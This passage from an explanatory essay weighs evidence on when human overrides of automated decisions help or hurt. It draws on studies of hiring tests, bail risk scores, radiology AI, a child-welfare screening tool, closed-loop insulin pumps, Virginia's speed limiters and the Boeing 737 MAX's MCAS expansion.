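More generally, let p be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and s the share of its correct outputs that they spoil. The joint error rate is

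p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s.

Removing the reviewers reduces errors only if they spoil more awards than they correct, that is, if (1 − p)s is greater than pc. In this office they would have to spoil more than 12.5 per cent of the correct awards, over six times as many as they do. But if the software got only 2 per cent of awards wrong, the same reviewers would correct 10 errors in every 1,000 awards and introduce nearly 20. So, with the same reviewers, the case for removing them gets stronger as the software improves. When bad software causes the weak result, performance-linked expansion therefore gives the software more authority just when the case for doing so is weaker.

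The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that the software would perform the same without reviewers. Studies of overrides could show whether real reviewers are more like the helpful ones or the harmful ones.

### Raw and corrected success rates

The manager could have avoided the mistake by measuring how often the software's awards were right before the reviewers changed them. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), which discusses AI systems that delegate work to other models and tools, distinguishes the *raw* success rate, the share of outputs that are right before correction, from the *corrected* rate, the share that are right afterwards. In the housing office, the raw rate is 80 per cent and the corrected rate is 88.4 per cent. Azevedo argues that decisions about a system's authority should depend on its raw rate, because the corrected rate also reflects how diligent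 the reviewers are.

He calls the problem *masking* and measures it by dividing the corrected rate by the raw rate. His formula for the corrected rate is

corrected = raw + (1 − raw)c,

which assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. In one of his examples, the raw rate is 66.7 per cent and reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors. The corrected rate is then 90 per cent, so the system looks 35 per cent more competent than it is. Azevedo mainly worries that good corrected results will earn a weak system too much authority. But reviewers can mask a system's faults even when the joint result is bad. The housing office knew that 11.6 per cent of awards were wrong, and without the reviewers' corrections it would have known that the software was considerably worse than that.

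Azevedo also calculates how much review a quality target requires. The share of outputs that people must review is at least

(target − raw) / ((1 − raw)c).

For the housing office this is (0.92 − 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.5), or 1.2. The reviewers would have to check 120 per cent of the awards, so the office cannot reach its target with this software and these reviewers. Under Azevedo's method, an organisation in this position should not give the system more authority, and should not delegate the task at all until it finds a better system, improves the reviewing or splits the task into parts the system can handle.

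The paper's main theorem is about something narrower. It treats each case as a yes-or-no answer passing through a noisy channel, which gets the answer wrong with probability ε₀ if nobody reviews it and with a smaller probability ε₁ if somebody does. If the organisation can afford to review a share B of cases, the channel's capacity is

C(B) = (1 − B)[1 − H(ε₀)] + B[1 − H(ε₁)],

where H(ε) measures, in bits, how uncertain an error rate of ε leaves the answer. Azevedo proves that information can pass through almost without error at any rate below C(B), but not at any rate above it. With the housing office's figures, and again assuming that reviewers spoil nothing, capacity is about 0.53 bits per case when they check everything and 0.28 when they check nothing.

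The proof assumes that error rates are below one half, that errors in different cases are independent, and that the organisation logs every review. It also assumes that reviewers pick cases at random, whereas real reviewers often look for suspicious ones. The theorem applies to long batches of cases encoded together, and no housing office encodes cases this way. It therefore doesn't prove that using raw rates leads to better decisions about authority. Azevedo's evidence that it does comes from simulations, in which a policy based only on corrected rates gave systems 36 per cent too much authority. The simulations share the theory's simplifications, such as a fixed catch rate, and he has not tested the method in a working organisation.

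The recommendation to record both rates doesn't depend on the theorem, though. To compute them, an institution must save the system's output before anyone changes it, the final decision, and a log of who reviewed the case and what they changed. It also needs the right answer for a random sample of cases, preferably from auditors who don't know which answer came from the software. The sample must include cases that nobody changed, since these contain the errors that reviewers missed. Azevedo warns that unrecorded overrides can distort the corrected rate and that an unrepresentative set of reviewed errors can distort the estimated catch rate. If staff type in the information the software uses, the raw rate also depends on what they enter, so auditors would have to check the inputs separately.

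### How the nearest person gets the blame

Without such records, people often blame whoever was there. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person instead absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

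One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water in part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also could not read a crucial water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

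News reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Years later, a journalist said in a documentary that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not intervened. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But their instruments were misleading, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose clogging led to the maintenance work.

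The journalist may well have been right about that morning, but it would be a mistake to conclude that operators should lose the power to intervene. Anyone who argues this is blaming the operators for the lack of a gauge they needed. That makes the equipment's record look better than it was and the operators' record look worse, so comparing the two seems to favour automation. The argument also leaves out every occasion on which operators prevented an accident. Removing the operators would not have freed the jammed valve or opened the closed one. The commission didn't conclude that operators should lose this power, and one of its central recommendations was to pay more attention to how people and control systems work together. Three Mile Island is therefore a case of misplaced blame but not of performance-linked expansion.

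Formal rules can misplace blame as well. Elish points out that regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the certification rules treat only the pilot as having failed. An organisation that classifies failures this way will record a failed handover as human error even if it designed the handover badly.

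Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Misplaced blame is more likely straight after a highly publicised failure, when managers are also under the most pressure to respond.

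People can end up in a moral crumple zone even after they lose the override, as the Australian assessors did.

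## Whether removing human discretion improves results

In the housing example, the case for keeping the reviewers depended on two invented numbers, the share of the software's errors they caught and the share of its correct awards they wrongly changed. Several research teams have looked for the real equivalents in hiring, bail and medicine. They mostly found that people overrule predictions badly on average, which is the strongest evidence for making a system's output binding. Outside the laboratory, though, researchers can only estimate what would have happened without the override.

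### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms bought an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Hiring managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms worried most about turnover, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

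The test itself helped. Sites adopted it at different times, and people hired with it stayed about 25 per cent longer than people hired without it, after adjustments for site, date and local conditions. So the ratings contained useful information. But a manager who picks a yellow applicant over a green one may have learnt something important in the interview, so this result doesn't show that managers should have to follow the ratings.

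To tell good exceptions from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues used a simple model. A manager's payoff from hiring someone is

(1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the worker's value to the firm and b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a false impression of talent. The weight k lies between 0 and 1. A manager with k = 0 departs from the test only when she has better information, so her exceptions should improve her hires. If managers who make more exceptions end up with worse hires, some of those exceptions must come from bias or error.

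The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one in the same pool unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the maximum possible in that pool to get an exception rate, which averaged 22 per cent. Among managers at the same site choosing from similar applicants, those with a rate one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time.

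One weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned a manager down and she then hired a yellow one, she would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held in pools that had at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants about 12 per cent longer. Green applicants who had been passed over for a yellow one stayed 4 per cent longer, but that estimate was too noisy to rely on. In six firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

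Every manager in this study kept the power to make exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so their results are better evidence for reducing exceptions than for banning them. They suggest that a firm might limit the number of exceptions, or restrict only the managers who make the most. They also warn that discretion may be worth more in skilled jobs, citing research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed signs of quality that CVs and other metrics did not capture.

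### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, and those who got a job later provide only some of the missing information. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

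Suppose software would release 1,000 defendants with low risk scores and detain 1,000 with high ones. A judge overrules it 400 times, detaining 200 of the low-score defendants and releasing 200 of the high-score ones, so she also releases 1,000 people. Of those she releases, 80 of the 800 low-score defendants and 60 of the 200 high-score defendants miss court or face a new arrest, which is a misconduct rate of 14 per cent.

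The software's rate depends on what the 200 low-score defendants in jail would have done if released, which the court's data can't show. If they were like the low-score defendants she released, 20 of them would have got into trouble, the software's rate would have been 10 per cent, and her overrides did harm. If she noticed something in their files and 100 of them would have got into trouble, the software's rate would have been 18 per cent, and her overrides prevented 40 incidents on balance.

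If courts assign cases more or less at random, researchers can estimate how many detained defendants would have got into trouble if released. The first judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants with low scores, and 10 per cent of those released got into trouble. Suppose a more lenient judge gets a similar mix of defendants and releases 900 of every 1,000 with low scores, and 11 per cent of them get into trouble. If the trend continues, releasing all 1,000 would give about 12 per cent, or 120 people. The first judge's released defendants account for 80 of these, so about 40 of the 200 she detained would have got into trouble. The software's rate would have been 12 per cent, and her overrides raised misconduct by two points.

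### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. Software scored each defendant on factors such as age and criminal history, then recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The researchers compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate, because otherwise a judge could look less accurate merely for being more lenient.

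On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked the cases at random. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the court could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions.

This result depends heavily on the random assignment. When the researchers left it out and considered only the extremes, in which either all of the detained defendants would have got into trouble or none would, the share of judges who did worse than the software could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Even with random assignment, the method relies on extending a trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. Many of the judges already released nearly everyone with a low enough score, so the researchers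 didn't have to extend it far.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in its data, but they seem to have made better use of information the software didn't use. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

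A court might therefore want to take the override from most judges and leave it with the best. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Politics and years of experience don't help much either, since the better and worse judges were similar in both, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Training may be more practical, and the researchers suggest teaching judges which facts outside the score are worth considering.

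Two features of this court make the result hard to apply elsewhere. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. Before Australian aged care assessors lost the power to override the software, they could spend three hours with an applicant, which gave them far more chance to learn information the software lacked. The law also gave the judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Agencies that must weigh several aims cannot use one number to judge whether staff or software does better.

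Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow the software's recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates changed little. The change was temporary and involved only one kind of override, so it is a weak test of full automation, but it suggests that following the software's recommendations more often need not improve results much.

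### Radiologists with and without predictions

Medical images avoid the selective labels problem, because several people and software can read the same X-ray. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave chest X-rays to 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read them with the software's estimate of how likely each disease was, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. In one part of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Five senior chest specialists supplied the standard for judging accuracy, so "accurate" here means close to expert opinion, which can be wrong.

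The software alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy rose when the predictions were highly confident and fell when the predictions were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the software did not have, did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as an independent second opinion even though both opinions came partly from the same image. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. In the researchers' model, a radiologist who made only the first mistake would still do better with the software than without it, but the second mistake can make the radiologist do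 worse with the software.

Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best arrangement is to use the software's prediction to decide who diagnoses each patient. The software would diagnose some patients alone, and radiologists would diagnose the rest, usually without seeing the prediction. This would considerably widen the software's authority, since no human would review the diagnoses it makes alone, but it would not remove radiologists everywhere.

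The 78 per cent figure in this experiment is for an image classifier from 2019, and current software might outperform more radiologists. That would strengthen the case for sending it more patients, but radiologists would still have to learn how to combine its opinion with their own reading of the same image.

### What newer AI has changed

The broadest evidence comes from two reviews by the same team. One of them, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that was not generative. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

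Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first one. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. But they again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval overlaps with the earlier one, so we can't conclude that the shortfall has grown, but there is no sign that generative AI has eliminated it.

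The comparison is between people working with AI and whichever of the two does better alone, which is sometimes the person, so it doesn't show that removing people generally improves results. In the 2024 review, people with AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. If the housing office's caseworkers are more accurate than its software, making the software's output binding would lose both their better judgment and the benefit of combining the two. The office would have to test each separately to find out which is more accurate, and few researchers do this. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 review included a measurement of the AI alone.

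The method may also exaggerate the shortfall a little, because whichever of the two scores better in an experiment has probably had some good luck, just as the worst of twenty housing offices has probably had some bad luck. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

*AutoAnalysis* has weaknesses too. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They accepted only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used older models than organisations are buying now. The paper also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, but it fits with the radiology result, in which dividing the cases between people and AI worked better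 than having both work on each case.

### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

In all of these studies the software worked as its makers intended. De-Arteaga and her co-authors had a rare chance to study what people do when software malfunctions. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Staff then decided whether to send someone to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-scoring reports uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the tool, often by recording zeros where a family had a history with public services, so some of the scores staff had seen were wrong.

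De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and looked at 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff sent investigators to almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the rest. If staff had followed the tool blindly, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. Among reports that should have had a top score, the investigation rate was about the same however far the displayed score fell short, even by more than 12 points.

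Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They noticed them mainly at the top of the scale, where they investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the tool had mistakenly marked for near-automatic investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all the reports it had marked that way.

Investigators' findings support the staff's choices. Among families in the same 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This evidence has its own selective labels problem, since nobody visited the families whose reports staff turned away.

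The staff may have done so much better than most of the bail judges because they often had the facts that the fault had left missing from the tool's data. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had listened to the call and could look up the family's correct records. They had also learnt the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether later recruits, who had always worked with a score, would be as good at spotting a wrong one. This doesn't show that staff could have improved on a correct score, and most of the errors were small. But if the tool's output had been binding, every error large enough to change a decision would have affected that decision.

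### Why a poor average does not justify removing every override

An override can therefore add errors in normal times and still be worth keeping. Suppose the housing office uses the better software from the earlier calculation, and its reviewers normally add about 10 errors per 1,000 awards. Then a database fault raises the software's error rate from 2 to 20 per cent for a month, and the same reviewers remove 84 errors per 1,000 awards. This offsets the errors they add in more than eight normal months. A study of only the normal months would correctly find that the reviewers added errors, but it would miss this benefit.

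This assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors during the fault. They might catch more, as the Allegheny staff could when they had the right records, or they might have stopped checking closely because the software was usually right. Keeping the override as insurance only makes sense if it works when something breaks. An organisation can test that by adding deliberately wrong outputs to the reviewers' work.

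Averages also combine good overrides with bad ones, and an organisation can often keep some overrides without keeping them all. It can cap the number of exceptions, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest, or let people decide the cases where the software is least certain, as in the radiology proposal. Allegheny County made one kind of override harder by requiring a supervisor's approval, and staff still used it. All of these measures restrict discretion less than making the software's output binding, and they let the organisation keep measuring the overrides that remain.

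### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) starts from much the same evidence about human error but reaches a very different conclusion. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and related papers that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight, in which people understand the system, can overrule it and don't depend on it.

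Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms in the way policies require. An official who approves every recommendation still technically complies with a ban on solely automated decisions. People with real discretion often use it badly. He cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who overruled risk scores to detain more people. Training and explicit instructions to check the software do not reliably stop people from deferring to it. Green treated the Allegheny study as an exception. The evidence on explanations has become more mixed since he wrote. He found that explanations from an algorithm did not help people use it well, but in the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that provided explanations.

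His second objection is that oversight rules make bad software easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green thinks this gave judges contradictory instructions. There is no point in using the score if it may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway, but it has to influence sentences to improve them. The promise of a human check also made the tool's faults seem acceptable and moved responsibility from the officials who chose the tool to the people using it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

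The human check may also be less independent than a court assumes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who has followed the official advice may expect less criticism if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, the software has some authority over the result even though the judge is free to ignore it.

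Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the finding that people overrule algorithms badly. Angelova and colleagues use it to argue that automation would reduce misconduct. Green says that if officials trust an algorithm only because they expect people to overrule it often, they should improve it or, if they can't, stop using it. He rejects simply dropping human oversight and letting the algorithm decide.

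They disagree partly because they have different software in mind. The bail tool predicted misconduct better than most of the judges did, and the law required judges to do little else. Green is mainly worried about tools that are inaccurate or biased, or that omit something the decision should take into account. Removing the person would not fix those faults. Evidence about the quality of overrides therefore cannot settle which remedy is right, because that depends on how good the software's own decisions are and how well the staff would do without it.

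When staff and software get weak results together, an organisation that already has the software tends to compare only keeping the override with removing it, and to overlook a third option, which is having staff decide without the software. Green's proposal would restore that option. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any human oversight works as intended. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green designed this for new systems, but an agency could apply the same test before removing an override. It would then have to show that the software alone does better than both staff using the software and staff working without it.

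## Insulin pumps, speed limiters and the Boeing 737 MAX: testing wider authority before granting it

Arguments for removing an override usually assume that the system would do better with more authority, and an organisation can often test this before acting on it. In medicine, road safety and aviation, weak results have led people to give software control over a patient's insulin, a driver's speed and an aircraft's tail. Some of them knew much more than others beforehand about how the software would perform in its new role.

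### Poor glucose control as a ground for automated insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need it from injections or a pump. Too little insulin over many years can damage the eyes, kidneys and heart, and too much can make glucose dangerously low (hypoglycaemia).

A *hybrid closed loop* system takes over part of the dosing. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, explains how it works in *Information about hybrid closed loop systems*. A sensor continuously measures glucose in the fluid between the body's cells. An algorithm uses the readings to calculate how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The sensor then detects the effect on glucose, and the algorithm adjusts the next dose. The system is called hybrid because people must still set some doses themselves,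 for example around meals.

NICE's *Hybrid closed loop systems for managing blood glucose levels in type 1* (2023), usually known as TA943, contains the English rules on who can have one. The rules use a blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the last 8 to 12 weeks. People with type 1 diabetes should generally aim for 6.5 per cent or lower. According to NICE's *Recommendations*, an adult qualifies for the automated system if their HbA1c is 7.5 per cent (58 mmol/mol) or more despite the best possible management with a pump or a glucose monitor. Adults with disabling hypoglycaemia also qualify. Children and people who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy don't need a poor result to qualify.

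For many adults, then, software takes control of their insulin because their earlier treatment, not the software, gave a weak result. Researchers had already tested the software in that role.

NICE's *Committee discussion* describes randomised trials and a pilot study of adults in the health service. Most of the trials compared the automated system with a pump and a real-time glucose monitor that were not linked by an algorithm, so the groups differed mainly in whether a person or an algorithm adjusted the dose. When NICE's assessors pooled the trials, automation lowered HbA1c by an extra 0.29 percentage points in people who had started at between 7.3 and 8.3 per cent. In the pilot study, HbA1c fell by 1.5 points, from about 9.4 per cent.

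The pilot had no control group, so it can't show how much of that fall came from the algorithm. Its participants had previously used monitors they had to scan, so they got a better monitor at the same time as the algorithm. If clinics chose people partly because of an unusually bad recent test, regression to the mean would also have produced some of the improvement. But the trials may understate the benefit for many patients, because people who volunteer tend to be better at managing their diabetes, and clinicians expect people with higher HbA1c to improve more.

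The committee eventually used an estimated benefit of 0.59 points for an adult who starts at 7.5 per cent and switches from a pump and a scanned monitor. Automating the doses accounted for only 0.23 points, and the better monitor accounted for the other 0.36. The estimate is very uncertain because the assessors had only five studies to work out how the benefit changes with the starting level.

The effect was too small to justify the price. Under the committee's preferred assumptions, the system cost £104,003 for each extra year of life in full health, about five times what the committee was willing to accept. It therefore recommended the system only if the manufacturers agreed a discount. The calculation left out some benefits, such as relief for parents who wake several times a night to check a child's glucose.

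Poor control is a sensible ground for access partly because it helps to predict who will benefit. In the assessors' scenarios, the cost of an extra healthy year fell from £158,444 for people starting at 7.4 per cent to £50,243 for people starting at 9 per cent, because those with worse control gained more. NICE didn't need to establish whether the patient, the equipment or the disease had caused the poor control, since the trials had compared automated and manual dosing directly.

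TA943 sets no date for going back to manual dosing, but it requires support from a trained medical team and a patient or carer who is able to use the system.

### A speed limiter instead of a suspended licence

On 1 July 2026 Virginia became the first American state to let judges order speed limiters for convicted drivers (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). The device uses GPS to find the speed limit on each road and stops the car from exceeding it. The driver still steers, brakes and chooses any lower speed. According to WTVR's *New Virginia law allows judges to require speed-limiting tech for some drivers* (2026), the driver can exceed the limit for a few seconds to overtake.

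A court can order the device after a conviction for reckless driving, and the state's motor vehicle department can require it for drivers with too many demerit points. Accounts differ on whether a court must order it for reckless drivers caught at over 100 miles per hour. Plural Policy's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; established, penalty* (2025), a summary of the bill, says that it must, but Boleman and other reporters describe the order as optional.

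The original bill would have required the limiter for two to six months, but the governor had the legislature let the court set the period, according to Northern Virginia Magazine and WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting*. Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, drivers enrolled because of demerit points must keep the limiter for nine months and complete a driver improvement course. During the programme they may drive only cars fitted with a working limiter, and tampering with one is a crime.

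A speed limiter gives software less power than it may seem to. The driver never had a right to exceed the speed limit, so the device mostly enforces a rule that already applied. The alternative is a suspended licence, so a driver with a limiter also has more freedom than one who obeys a suspension.

The conviction is good evidence that this driver speeds, whereas the housing office had only an error rate for caseworkers and software together. If the device works and has the right speed limit, the car will spend less time above that limit. The state must certify each type of device as accurate and reliable before anyone can sell or lease it for the programme.

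The programme is too new to show whether it prevents crashes. A driver who obeys a suspension can't crash, so replacing suspensions with limiters could increase the number of dangerous drivers on the road. But if many suspended drivers drive anyway, limiters could make them safer. Virginia would have to compare similar offenders under the two penalties and keep following them after the limiters come off. The state's total number of speed-related crashes, 25,274 in 2023, won't help much because it will mostly reflect drivers who never had a limiter.

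The law provides some of the necessary data by requiring each device to keep an electronic log that it can send to the commission running the programme within 24 hours of collecting the data.

### How MCAS moved the aircraft's tail

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In the MAX, extra thrust at a high angle pushed the nose up further. The control column also offered too little resistance in one manoeuvre that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to test.

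Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these didn't solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. This history comes mainly from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

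MCAS controlled the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pivots to push the nose up or down. According to slides from SINTEF (2020), the final version operated only when the pilots were flying without the autopilot, the flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed. MCAS then moved the stabiliser to push the nose down until the angle fell below the threshold or the movement reached its limit. If the angle still seemed too high, it could activate again.

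The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down.

The original version of MCAS on the 737 MAX could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It operated only at higher speeds and when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, which rarely happens on a passenger flight.

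### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In early 2016, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March, managers approved a version of MCAS that could operate at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit.

The weak result was real, and giving MCAS more authority was a reasonable response, because a tail surface produces less force at low speed and has to move further to have the same effect. But the test pilots' complaint was about how the aircraft handled when its sensors were working, so it provided no evidence about how a more powerful MCAS would respond to a false sensor reading.

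Boeing's hazard assessment considered unintended activation for only three seconds, in which the stabiliser could move up to 0.81 degrees, as Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigation. At that rate, the original MCAS would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, so a three-second scenario would have covered the full movement from a single activation. The new version needed about nine seconds to reach its limit, so the same scenario covered only a third of the possible movement. The scenario also left out repeated activations.

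Boeing rated the failure "Major", which did not require a more rigorous analysis, according to the Indonesian conclusions quoted by AirInsight. The rating also did not require a second sensor.

Boeing employees raised both problems before the aircraft entered service. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was counteracting his attempts to adjust the stabiliser. When one engineer raised a concern, a colleague replied that he didn't think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Attendees at a review meeting concluded that a false reading did not require a redesign. They approved smaller changes, and the meeting notes on these read "All changes are minimal / low collateral damage, therefore no additional flight testing".

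Boeing later told the House committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage such a failure with well-understood techniques. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". That test took place years before the expansion, so even the narrower version may have been less safe than Boeing assumed.

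The FAA was poorly placed to catch the mistake. An international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in certification flights. Yet some of the final flight tests in late 2016 still used the older, weaker version, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

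### The crashes and the pilots' override

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS activate more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to control the plane. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The House committee, relying on Ethiopia's interim investigation, concluded that false sensor data had triggered MCAS on that flight too.

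Pilots did have ways to overrule MCAS. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that they could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheel. They could also disconnect its motor with two cutout switches, then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. But Boeing had to modify a more instinctive override so that MCAS could work. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally prevents the stabiliser from pushing the nose down.

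Pilots also didn't know that MCAS existed. About three hours after Boeing managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee couldn't determine whether the chief technical pilot did.

The previous evening, another crew had used the cutout switches to save the same Lion Air aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain eventually disconnected the motor. When he reconnected it, the nose went down again, so he switched it off and the crew flew on to Jakarta using manual trim. The captain mentioned none of this in his written report on the aircraft's faults, so the engineers who worked on it overnight had no record that the crew had needed the override.

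Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but both Lion Air crews took about eight, according to Malaysiakini. At the rate in Boeing's assessment, the stabiliser could move more than two degrees in eight seconds. The false reading also set off a stall warning and caused the speed and altitude displays to disagree, which made the cause harder to recognise. Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would react to these alerts together.

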